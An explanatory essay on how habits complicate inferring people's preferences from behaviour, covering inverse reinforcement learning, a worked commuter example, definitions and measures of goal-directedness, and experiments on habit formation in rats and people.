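# Habit, ritual and rigid behaviour when preferences are inferred from flexibility

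## How preferences are inferred from behaviour, and why habits matter

Economists, cognitive scientists and AI researchers want to know what people prefer, but most of what they can observe is what people do. They usually assume that people choose, at least roughly, whatever serves them best, and infer preferences from those choices. Economists call these revealed preferences because, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains, a person's choices supposedly reveal them.

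The assumption that behaviour reveals preferences is harder to defend when the behaviour is habitual. People keep driving the old road after a faster one opens, and keep up routines whose purpose they have forgotten. It is hard to tell whether such behaviour is evidence of what they want, and this matters to anyone who builds a system that will act on its conclusions about people.

### Why infer a reward instead of copying behaviour

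A value learner is a system that infers what people want from what they do or say, in order to act on it. The person it observes is called the demonstrator, even if she doesn't intend to demonstrate anything. The system tries to infer her reward function, a numerical statement of how good each state or action is for her. A driver's reward function might subtract one point for every minute on the road and ten more for a stretch of motorway she dislikes. An observer can't see this function directly, but can record her policy by watching enough of her drives. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as a left turn at a certain junction nine times in ten.

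Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, given an assumption about how the demonstrator chooses. (Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward function and finds a policy that earns a lot of reward.) Ng and Russell introduced the problem in 2000, and the abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defines it as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". "Optimal" is an assumption about the planner, the process that turns a reward function into a policy, including its errors and limits. The planner made no errors in that first version, but most later work allows some.

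Copying a person's policy would be simpler than inferring her preferences, because it needs no theory of the person, only enough examples of what she did in which situation. But a copied policy remains tied to the conditions under which someone recorded it, whereas a reward can in principle carry over to new ones (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Even slight changes in the environment will probably make a learned policy unusable, according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). If the council closes the left-hand road, for example, "turn left at the junction" is useless, but we can still choose a route for her if we know that she wants to be at work by nine and hates motorways. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted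 in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

Economists also infer preferences to predict how people would act under new conditions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey that compares the machine-learning method with its older counterpart in econometrics, gives the example of Danish car taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation, so past records alone cannot show what people would do under a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues used car buyers' behaviour under the existing tax to estimate their preferences, then computed how people with those preferences would act under other taxes. They found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

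The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in route recommendation. Google Maps researchers used 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, which captured how travellers weigh traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on it improved the researchers' measure of global route quality by 16 to 24%.

Many different reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Villin and colleagues explain that demonstrations in one fixed environment leave part of the reward undetermined, however many are collected, though earlier work showed that watching the same expert in as few as two sufficiently different environments can determine it. This method depends on an expert who works out the best course afresh in each environment. Villin and colleagues extend their results to experts who fall short of this, with an added error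 proportional to the shortfall. A person who carries on as before when the environment changes is one such expert, so habit distorts the comparison between environments that the method relies on.

### The standard choice rule

Real people do not take the best option every time, so the planner needs some room for error. The most common way to provide it is this rule:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

Here the value of an action is the total reward the person can expect from it, and ∝ means "proportional to". The rule is called Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in statistical mechanics, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes it as the standard model of human decision-making. The choice precision β (often called the "rationality parameter" in the literature) sets how strongly differences in value affect choices.

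Suppose a traveller who cares only about time chooses between two routes, one five minutes shorter than the other. If β is zero, value has no influence and she takes each route on half of days. She takes the shorter one on 56% of days at β = 0.05 per minute, 73% at 0.2, and more than 99% at 1. As β grows without limit, her probability of taking the shorter route approaches 100%.

The randomness can be explained in more than one way. In the econometric version that Rawat and Rust derive, the person always picks the option that is best for her that day, and her choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything that affects them, such as an errand or a sore knee. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a different derivation, taken from work by Ortega and Braun, which starts with an agent who is indifferent among her options and has limited effort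 to spend on finding out which are good. The exponential rule is then her best policy, and β measures the effort. It is strange to assume that someone who has made the same journey for ten years starts out indifferent.

If a value learner sets β too high, it will treat every slip as a strong sign of preference. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating β is particularly harmful. It also reports that a value learner that estimates β from the data can approximate many known systematic biases well enough to infer better rewards. However, a better estimate of β may not be enough to account for habits.

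### A commuter and her old route

Suppose a commuter's usual route takes 30 minutes. A shortcut of 25 minutes opens, and she knows about it. She nevertheless takes the old route on 77% of days. With β = 0.2 per minute, and if only minutes counted, the rule would predict the old route on about 27% of days. To explain the other 50 points, a value learner has to suppose that something besides minutes counts. For two options the rule can be turned round to give the difference in value:

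value of old route − value of shortcut = ln(0.77 / 0.23) / 0.2 ≈ 6 minutes

So the old route is worth about six minutes more to her overall. Since it also takes five minutes longer to drive, whatever she likes about it must be worth about eleven minutes a trip. A navigation system that used this figure would keep sending her the old way, and a planner deciding whether to close the old road would count the closure as a loss to her.

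This looks wrong, because nothing in the story suggests that she likes the old route. She may be in the usual lane before she has thought about it. Adjusting β doesn't help, because her choices fix only the product of β and the difference in value, at about 1.2. If β is 0.1, the old route's advantage grows to twelve minutes, and if β is 0.4, it shrinks to three, but no positive β puts the shortcut ahead. The standard rule allows for random error, which pulls choices towards an even split, but it can represent habit's pull towards the familiar option only as a difference in value.

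*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) warns that people depart from optimal choices in systematic ways, and that modelling those departures as random error risks wrong conclusions about what they prefer, even if the model predicts well. In the commuter's case, the six-minute figure reproduces her 77% exactly, so observing more ordinary mornings of the same kind will never show that it is wrong.

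Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, worked through a similar failure. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it to the last day. They compared a planner that is optimal apart from random error with one that could also be a hyperbolic discounter, giving outsized weight to costs and rewards that are close at hand. After six days of delay, inference with the first planner gave near certainty that Alice did not care about the task, while inference with the second never did. The observations were identical, so the conclusion depended on what the analyst had assumed about how she chooses. If the analyst assumed a planner that systematically picks what the person wants least, the commuter's 77% would show that she prefers the shortcut. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report, that even a bias towards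 simpler models of decision-making cannot rule out such implausible hypotheses.

The six-minute figure might still be right. The old route may go past a good bakery or avoid a junction that frightens her, and the Google Maps work found that travellers do trade time for such things. She may also like the familiarity, since a road she knows by heart leaves her free to think about something else. Eleven minutes seems a lot to give up for that, though not absurdly so. If she gives up the time knowingly, a system that sends her down the shortcut takes away something she values.

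The example deliberately rules out ignorance, since the woman knows about the shortcut, but ignorance can also make people stick to a route. In February 2014 a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of two days. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular commuters through the strike. Among those who had made the identical trip on every working day before it, the people who left their usual journey during the strike were about 5.4 percentage points more likely than the others to be travelling differently on the last working day of the data, a week after service returned to normal. Larcom and colleagues attribute this largely to poor information. The Underground's schematic map distorts distances, and the effect was stronger for people who lived where the distortion is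 worse. Their old routes looked like firm preferences, but some of these travellers had just never found the better one.

### Goal-directed actions and habits

Her case fits the distinction psychologists make between goal-directed actions and habits. A goal-directed action depends on what the person expects it to bring about and how much she wants that now. A habit is a response that a familiar situation triggers because of past repetition or reward, and it is slow to change when its consequences do. Rebar (2025), in *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought*, gives the example of standing at the same point on the station platform every morning. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe habitual behaviour as "divorced from the current value" of its outcome. It is quick and takes little computation but adapts badly, whereas goal-directed control adapts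 well but demands a lot of thought.

The flexibility test changes what actions lead to, or what outcomes are worth, and checks whether behaviour adapts. Suppose a commuter hears that roadworks have added twenty minutes to her usual route. If her choice of route is goal-directed, she will change roads the next morning, but if it is habitual, she might well take the usual route anyway. The results do not always fall clearly into one category or the other. *Hierarchical Action Control* states that showing an action is a habit "is not straightforward", and *Bad habits–good goals?*, a meta-analysis of research on habit and alcoholism, places each response on a continuum between habitual and goal-directed control.

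Habits make up so much of daily life that a value learner has to account for them. Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, asked 105 people in the UK and Australia six times a day for a week what they were doing and what had led to it. Participants reported that habit prompted 65% of their behaviours and helped them carry out 88%. They also reported that 76% matched their intentions, so at least 41% must have been both prompted by habit and intended. These are self-reports, and people may well attribute intentions to themselves after the fact. Even so, a value learner that discarded all habitual behaviour would lose most of its evidence, including much that matches what people intend. If it instead took all behaviour at face value, it would also learn from behaviour that people did not intend.

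There are three broad ways to interpret the commuter's mornings. On the discounting reading, rigid behaviour is little or no evidence of what a person wants, so the 77% should hardly change anyone's estimate of how she values the two roads. On the preference reading, a habit is evidence of what a person wants or once wanted, so the commuter likes the old road, or did when she settled on it. On the bounded-means reading, a habit serves a person's goals and saves the effort of thinking. A model of a planner that starts out favouring the familiar road can therefore fit the same 77% even if the commuter would rather save the five minutes.

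## Changing the circumstances to see whether a goal is at work

Watching more ordinary mornings won't show which reading is right, because some goal will fit whatever the commuter does. Suppose she earns one point each time she takes the old road and nothing otherwise. She then maximises her points by never leaving that road. A goal can be fitted in the same way to objects that have none. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, and so serves the goal of reducing the flow of water about as well as anything could.

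The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we may credit a thing with beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, an approach he called the intentional stance. It works poorly for a falling stone. As Orseau, McGill and Legg point out in *Agents and Devices* (2018), anyone who thinks the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it falls along a parabola, and it is easier to use Newton's laws. The stance works much better for people, but it doesn't identify the commuter's goal. As long as the old road is the fastest, "she wants to save time", "she likes this road" and "she turns left at the junction" all predict the same route. To distinguish them, an observer has to change the circumstances or wait for them to change.

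### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues propose a definition based on such changes, in which an agent is anything that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent, and its perfect fit is an accident.

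Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise. The mouse chooses a direction, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips and ends up on the opposite side. It can therefore get the cheese either by going where it meant to go or by slipping to where the cheese happens to be:

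chance of cheese if it chooses right = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

chance of cheese if it chooses left = 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

If the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, a mouse that wants cheese will choose right. If the experimenter then puts it on the left nine times out of ten, a mouse that wants cheese and knows about the move will choose left, while a mouse that goes right out of habit will still choose right.

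The experimenter can also leave the cheese where it is and change the ice, so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. Choosing left then gives the 0.70 chance, because the mouse will probably slide to the right. This test is harder to pass by luck. A mouse with a simple reflex to run towards cheese would follow the cheese when it moved, and would look as if it were weighing consequences. On the slippery floor, it would run towards the cheese and mostly slide away from it.

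A mouse that adapts to the ice might want the cheese, or it might want to be in the right-hand square. Kenton and colleagues use two conditions to identify what an agent wants for its own sake. The agent must still respond to changes in the thing when the experimenter cuts off everything it leads to, and must stop responding when the agent's own action no longer has any effects. The cheese meets both conditions. It leads to nothing further in the example, and a mouse whose choice doesn't influence where it ends up has no reason to respond to which side the cheese is on. The square fails the first condition because the mouse stops adjusting to the ice if it gets cheese equally often wherever it stands. The mouse therefore wanted the square only as a means to the cheese.

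The same reasoning applies to the commuter. Suppose she changes roads whenever traffic would make her late for nine o'clock, and her employer then introduces flexible hours, so nothing at work depends on when she arrives. If she still changes roads to arrive by nine, she values punctuality for itself, but if she stops, punctuality was a means to something else. The second condition excludes reactions that serve no purpose. She may grip the wheel harder whenever the radio reports a jam, but her grip has no effect on the journey, so it can't be a way of getting there on time.

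These labels depend on what the observer has put in the model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. If the observer leaves out the cheese, the right-hand square will look like something the mouse wants for its own sake. Punctuality may look like the commuter's final goal only because the model omits the colleague who makes coffee at nine. People also value some acts, such as prayer, for their own sake, and may keep performing them when the consequences change.

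### Why a failed test is ambiguous

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies the right agents and goals, but the proof needs strong assumptions. The experimenter must be able to impose any change on how one thing depends on another. The agent must know about each change, respond to it optimally in every situation, and never switch between equally good options for no reason. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds every decision but may also find some that aren't there. These conditions are that the model includes the goal or a step on the way to it, that the goal matters enough to shape behaviour, and that someone can make a change that alters the best action in a way that lets the agent respond.

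A commuter who wants to save time can fail the test if any of these conditions doesn't hold. She may not have heard about the shortcut, she may think five minutes too little to bother about, or she may know and care but still take her usual lane out of habit. The assumption of optimal response rules out habits from the start, since anyone who responded optimally to every change she knew of would have none. So if she doesn't adapt, either she lacks the goal or one of the assumptions is false, and we can't tell which from the test. This is an instance of a general problem, that behaviour alone doesn't determine both what a person wants and how she chooses. A positive result is more informative. If she changes roads when the roadworks start, changes back when they end, and does neither on days when she has nowhere to be, it is hard to explain her driving without supposing that she wants to save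 time.

The test depends on what it means for an agent to know about a change. The mouse can learn by trial and error if the experimenter repeatedly puts it in the squares with the new arrangement. Kenton and colleagues measure its policy only once the learning has settled, strictly speaking after infinitely many rounds. Failing to respond to a surprise change in a single round doesn't count against the mouse, because it had no chance to adapt. In the discussion of *Discovering Agents* on the forum LessWrong, Roman Leventov objected that people don't fit this model, since they can reflect and change their policy after a single event. The criticism is fair, but this ability also makes people easier to test than mice because, as Kenton and colleagues note, experimenters can simply tell them about a change.

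### Belief, desire and the digger wasp

Three decades earlier, the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson proposed a similar test for animals in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990). They gave two criteria for when we are entitled to explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires. Under the belief criterion, the action must depend on the animal's knowledge that the action produces the outcome, so it should change when the animal learns that this is no longer true. Under the desire criterion, the action must depend on how much the animal wants the outcome, so it should change when the animal stops wanting that outcome. In laboratory tests on rats and people, contingency degradation applies the belief criterion by breaking the link between an action and its reward, and outcome devaluation applies the desire criterion by making the reward unwanted.

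Both changes to the mouse's squares test belief, because they alter what a step to the right leads to. To test desire, the experimenter could feed the mouse cheese until it no longer wanted any. Roadworks test the commuter's belief, while a day off tests her desire. If she sets out to visit a friend on Saturday but turns off towards the office, her turn fails the desire criterion, because she doesn't want to be at the office.

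An experiment that Hershberger published in 1986 shows how easily observers can mistake a reflex for a goal-directed action. He made a food bowl move in the same direction as a chick but twice as fast, so that the chick could reach the food only by running away from it. The chicks kept chasing the bowl. Running to food looks purposeful, but theirs failed the belief criterion, as a cheese-chasing mouse would on the slippery floor. However, the chicks were in a very strange world, since every other object a chick meets gets closer when the chick approaches it. A person might also take some time to learn to walk away from a door in order to reach it.

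The best-known example of this kind is the story of a digger wasp, which Dennett retold in *Elbow Room* (1984) and elsewhere. A female of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the account that Dennett used, the experimenter did this forty times, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. Although the inspection looks like sensible caution, she repeated it even when she had just seen that the burrow was in order.

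The story is less clear-cut than its fame suggests. In *The Sphex story* (2013), Keijzer went back to the original observations by the nineteenth-century entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre. Fabre had also described a colony whose wasps took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. An observer who had tested only one colony, or stopped after the second attempt, would have reached the wrong conclusion about some of these wasps.

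### Habits and the process that made them

The wasp's routine fails when an entomologist interferes, but it works almost everywhere else because evolution shaped it. Kenton and colleagues address this kind of case with the example of a thermostat. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room got cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent under their definition. But its designers would have built a different one if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same is true of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the policy no longer adapts once training ends. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents "often derive much of their goal-directedness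 from the process that creates them".

A reader on LessWrong asked whether a spinal reflex would count as a policy, and doubted that such questions have right answers. One of the paper's authors replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so its agency belongs to evolution, much as a thermostat's belongs to its designers. The author suggested calling agents that adapt by themselves "proper agents", and included humans because we can adjust to a new environment without evolving again.

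The paper's claim about people is more qualified. It classes them as agents because they would "usually" adapt if suitably informed, and it opens by observing that people may be almost perfect agents in some contexts and easy to manipulate, like tools, in others. Habit could explain some of the exceptions. A habit resembles a trained policy that has stopped or nearly stopped learning, and a value learner might be able to recover the person's goals from the process that formed the habit.

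This will sometimes work, but the process may have served somebody else's goals. The thermostat is evidence of what its designers wanted. If a woman checks her phone forty times a day, alerts that an app company designed to bring her back may have largely formed the habit. The habit would have been different if the company had wanted something different, so it is evidence of the company's goals at least as much as of hers.

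### Three commuters

Suppose roadworks lengthen the drive on the old road from 30 minutes to 50, while the shortcut still takes 25. A neighbour tells the commuter this on Sunday evening. Whether she counts as adapting to save time depends on how long the observer watches her and whether the observer also considers how she came to use her route.

| What she does | After one week | After three months | Including how she came by the route |
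|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut on Monday | Adapts | Adapts | Adapts |
| Moves over to the shortcut during the next five weeks | Rigid | Adapts | Adapts |
| Never leaves the old road | Rigid | Rigid | Depends on why she first took it |

The commuter who changes her route on Monday has adapted because of one sentence from her neighbour. She might just be doing as the neighbour suggests, so a careful observer would wait until the roadworks ended and see whether she went back to her old route.

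The slow adapter is harder to judge. The procedure in *Discovering Agents* assesses behaviour after learning has settled, so it counts her as an agent who wants to save time. An observer who stops on Friday sees only a habit. Treating her as rigid is more useful for predicting Tuesday's traffic, but her eventual use of the shortcut matters to someone deciding whether to keep it open. There are also two possible explanations for her five-week delay. She may have meant to change and kept forgetting, or she may have tried the shortcut by chance a few times and found the drive more pleasant. In the second case, the consequences of her behaviour change it without any plan on her part. Kenton and colleagues' mouse may learn in that way too, so their definition doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

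If she never changes her route, her driving is like the thermostat. The route may once have been a good way to save time, but her driving doesn't respond to time now. Whether it was ever goal-directed depends on its history. If she compared the roads when she moved to the area, she would have formed a different habit had another road been faster, so the route does reflect a wish to save time, though an old one. If a colleague used to give her a lift that way, the route may not reflect that wish at all. Nobody can rerun her first month in the house, but the choices of neighbours who arrived after the shortcut opened would give a rough idea of what she might have done.

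It also matters how the woman who never changes learns that the shortcut takes 25 minutes. A notice in the local paper, a neighbour's remark and a drive down the shortcut needn't have the same effect on her. Some of the London commuters whom Larcom and colleagues studied had a map of the network available every day but found a better journey only when a strike forced them to try one. If she has only read the notice, the observer should drive her down the shortcut before concluding much about her. If she still takes the old road after that, she may simply like it enough to give up 25 minutes a trip. That is a lot of time, and this explanation becomes less likely the longer the roadworks make the drive.

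### Judging goals from recorded behaviour

Often an observer can't change the circumstances and has only a record of what happened. Orseau and colleagues compare two descriptions of such a record, one treating the system as a device with a rule that gives its response to each input, and the other treating it as an agent that pursues some goal with occasional errors. Starting from even odds, they use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each description according to how well it predicts the record. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a test of compression, because a system counts as an agent if a goal gives a short description of its behaviour.

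Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They compared describing the triangle as a device that reacts only to its last move and the cell in front of it with describing it as an agent heading for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by more than 200 million to one. They also clearly favoured it when the triangle followed the walls. The odds favoured the agent description when the triangle went straight to a balloon, and also, by nearly 100,000 to one, when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away. Although that path was inefficient, the balloon was hard to reach, and simple reactions would have been unlikely to take the triangle there.

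Like the 66-step path, the commuter's slow drive is strong evidence of a goal even though it wastes time. She is very likely going to work, because a set of reflexes that happened to end at her office every morning would take a very long description. An observer can therefore be confident of that goal without knowing whether she would take another road to reach it.

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to the method. The first is that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, there is nothing to compress. "Take the left-hand road" is about as short as any goal that would explain it, so the method is of little use for a choice between two roads. Orseau and colleagues come close to granting this when they call the thermostat a borderline case because "start heating when it gets cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. The second objection is that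 the method depends only on what a system actually does, so it might count the lucky rock as an agent.

The two definitions differ most clearly on skilled systems that no longer learn. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, included a network that could play at a high level by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues think it makes sense to describe the network as having a goal, since "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a list of its numerical weights. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the trained network on its own is generally not an agent. If someone changed the rules so that the player with less territory won, the network would presumably keep playing for more. Like a well-practised habit, its play looks purposeful under the conditions that formed it, so observing either one only in ordinary conditions can mislead.

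With a graded measure, we don't have to class every system as either an agent or not. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than an assumption of random choice does. They use the same exponential choice rule as inverse reinforcement learning and pick the β that fits best. The score is the average log probability of the actual choices under the fitted rule, minus their average log probability under random choice. If a mouse has two options and goes to the cheese 80% of the time, it scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If it always goes to the cheese, it scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. Doubling every reward value leaves the score unchanged because β adjusts to the scale of the reward.

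The commuter took the old road on 77% of days, which gives her a score of about 0.15 for saving time on this measure. She would get the same score if she had taken the faster road on 77% of days, because MacDermott and colleagues let β go negative and count a policy that systematically does badly at a goal as no less directed than one that does well. They mention that such policies could get a negative score instead, which would make hers −0.15.

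Her score for saving time could easily have had a different sign a year earlier. If her only alternative before the shortcut opened had taken 40 minutes, and she had taken the old road on 95% of days, her score would have been about 0.49. The same habit can produce both scores because the measure describes only how well a goal predicts behaviour in the recorded conditions. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that applying the measure to behaviour under deliberately changed conditions might fix it, but they leave that to future work.

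MacDermott and colleagues also found that a goal is harder to detect when it is easy to reach. In a small grid world with a cliff, they enlarged the area that counted as the goal and scored optimal policies for each size. The score for the true goal fell as the area grew, because more policies would have done well at it. Similarly, a commuter's choice between two roads that take equally long gives no evidence about how much she values her time. A low score can also mean that the observer has measured the wrong thing, and they warn against treating a lack of evidence for a goal as evidence that there is none. It is just as easy to infer a goal that isn't there, because any policy that never varies, like that of the one-point-per-trip commuter, gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly those actions.

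In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) turn Kenton and colleagues' definition into a three-part scale. They ask how a system generates actions towards an objective, how well it represents the outcomes of its actions, and how it adapts when those outcomes change. Thermostats score nothing on the last two. Humans score highest on all three because they can imagine what would have happened otherwise and can change their whole strategy. These grades describe what people can do. A driver who could explain three alternative routes may use none of that ability on a routine commute, so a high grade for people in general is little help in judging whether a goal is behind a particular turn.

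Some researchers doubt that any such measurement can be objective. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that a system has agency only relative to the observer's frame of reference. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises MacDermott and colleagues' definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It also argues that looking for goals inside the system would not avoid the problem, because deciding what counts is hard there too.

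The table of commuters partly supports them, since whether the slow adapter counts as rigid or flexible depends on when the observer stops watching. But the problem is less serious for a value learner than for someone who wants to list all the agents in the world. The commuter clearly has goals, and the only question is whether her route still serves them. Once the observer has specified the change, how the commuter hears of it and how long she has to respond, anyone can check whether she takes the other road.

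## How habits form, and what experiments on people have found

Psychologists have been running checks like this since the early 1980s, first on rats and later on people. The rats behaved much as the theory of habit predicts, but people mostly didn't, and researchers still disagree about why. This is partly because two accounts of how habits form give different explanations for why a commuter keeps taking her old road.

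### Stored values and repeated actions

In many computer models, a habit rests on a stored estimate of how well an action has paid off. Each time the action earns a reward r, the estimate Q moves part of the way towards it:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the step. Q is often called a cached value because it can be used without working out what the action will lead to.

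Suppose a rat gets a food pellet every time it presses a lever, each pellet is worth 10 to it, and α is 0.1. If Q starts at zero, it rises to 1 after one press, 1.9 after two, 6.5 after ten and 9.9 after fifty. A planner would instead multiply the chance that a press brings a pellet (here 1) by what a pellet is worth now, which gives 10.

The experimenter feeds the rat pellets in its home cage and then makes it sick, so that a pellet is worth −5. The planner's estimate for the lever immediately falls from 10 to −5. The cached value stays at 9.9, because Q changes only after a press and the rat hasn't pressed since. A rat that relies on Q will press as keenly as before when it returns to the lever.

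Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, proposed a model in which a response grows stronger because the animal made it, whatever it earned. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in a related chapter, find versions of this idea as far back as William James in 1890. A rule of the same shape as the first one illustrates it. Let H be the strength of a response, and replace the reward with a 1 whenever the animal makes that response and a 0 whenever it does something else:

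H ← H + α(1 − H) for the response made

H ← H + α(0 − H) for the others

With α at 0.1, H reaches 0.65 after ten presses and 0.99 after fifty. It would rise just as fast if the pellets had been foul from the start. Something else, usually the pursuit of a goal, has to start the animal pressing.

On both accounts, a well-trained rat will keep pressing after the pellets lose their value, but the accounts differ on what happens next. Suppose the commuter's reward is minus her driving time in minutes, so her old road has a cached value of −30. She once tried the shortcut on a bad day, which left its cached value at −40. Roadworks now make the old road take 50 minutes. With α at 0.1, each slow drive lowers the old road's value, and after the seventh it falls below −40. A driver who chooses by cached values will then switch to the shortcut without thinking about it.

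According to the repetition account, seven slow drives down the old road only strengthen the habit. She has to take the shortcut on purpose, and if the old habit starts at full strength and the new one at zero, the new one becomes stronger only after seven trips. Shenhav told The Brown Daily Herald (*Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward*, 2019) that "repeating an action will lead you to do that more". Unlike a value learner's cached value, which preserves some record of past rewards, a habit built by repetition records only past actions.

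### The overtrained rats

The standard experiment on outcome devaluation comes from Adams and Dickinson, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works. Hungry rats first learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets unwanted while the rats are away from the lever, either by letting them eat their fill or by giving them a drug that causes nausea after they eat the pellets. Finally, the rats go back to the lever.

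The lever delivers no pellets during this last stage. If it did, a rat could learn from each one that pressing was no longer worthwhile, and in the example above even the cached value would drop below zero after eleven sickening pellets. Since no pellets come, a rat that presses less must be combining two things it already knows, that the lever brings pellets and that it no longer wants them.

After moderate training, rats pressed a lever less once they no longer wanted the food it delivered, so their pressing was goal-directed. After extensive training, they kept pressing. Adams published this result in 1982, and the overtrained rat has been the model of a habit ever since. But rats that could choose between two responses during training stayed goal-directed however long it lasted. If people are similar, a commuter who has always had two roads to choose from may be slower to form a habit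 than one who has had only one.

In contingency degradation, the experimenters might change the lever so that pressing it makes a pellet less likely. Here too, how well animals adapt seems to depend on how much training they have had, although the evidence is mixed. The two tests are not interchangeable. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) point out in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that rats with damage to parts of the hippocampus can be unable to adjust to a changed contingency but still respond normally to devalued food. A person might likewise adapt quickly when she stops wanting something but slowly when her usual way of getting it stops working.

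### Attempts to train habits in people

The main prediction for people is that more practice makes behaviour less flexible. Tricomi and colleagues were the first to report this effect, in 2009. Their participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys to earn M&Ms and Fritos, while abstract patterns on a screen showed which key and which snack were available. Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three. Each then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed. When they returned to the task, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing for it.

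De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the same effect in five experiments between 2011 and 2016. The last two were close copies of Tricomi's, one in New York and one in Amsterdam.

| What people learned to do | Participants | Practice | How one outcome lost its worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock to the wrist | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected one wrist |
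| Press a pedal to avoid an unpleasant noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
| Press a key to collect coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Some coins began to cost points |
| Press a key for M&Ms or Fritos | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses in all | People ate their fill of one snack |
| Press a key for M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses in all | People ate their fill of one snack |

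People adapted in all five experiments, and extra practice made no reliable difference to how well they did so. For instance, after the experimenters disconnected one wrist, participants cut their responses to that side's signal by 74 percentage points and to the other side's by only 2. The noise experiment came closest to showing a training effect, but the results didn't rise with practice. If anything, the people with the most training adapted better than those with a moderate amount.

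These failures don't prove that practice has no effect. De Wit and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might have worked, and they cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit (range 18 to 254). They also wonder whether the noise and stress of the scanner helped Tricomi's participants form habits. De Wit's team repeated the instructions every day, including the advice that nobody had to keep pressing for a snack they didn't want, whereas Tricomi's three-day group heard this only on the first day.

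People in every group in the snack experiments kept pressing quite a lot for food they had just eaten too much of. The Amsterdam researchers then ran a faster test in which people named the snack they still wanted and were told to press only for that one. Out of 27 chances for each snack, they pressed about 22 times for the one they had named and fewer than three times for the other. Much of the earlier pressing may therefore have been due less to habit than to uncertainty about what the experimenter expected.

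The same article reports a problem for the cached-value account. Psychologists use a two-stage choice task to estimate how much someone relies on planning and how much on cached rewards. In two studies, people who planned more also adapted better when an outcome lost its value, but estimated reliance on cached rewards was unrelated to how well people adapted. If habits were cached values, people who relied more on cached rewards should have adapted worse.

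### Does one day of training already create a habit?

Pool and colleagues (2022) repeated Tricomi's experiment at several sites, and Gera and colleagues (2023) repeated it inside a scanner. Neither study found that three days of training made people less flexible than one day did. Because Gera's team used a scanner, their result makes it harder to attribute the original finding to the scanner.

However, both teams also sorted their participants by how much each had changed, and found that most people in both groups had barely adjusted. They proposed that a single day of the task is enough to form a habit in many people, so two more days add nothing. Pool and colleagues also found that people who reported more anxiety and worry were more likely to keep pressing.

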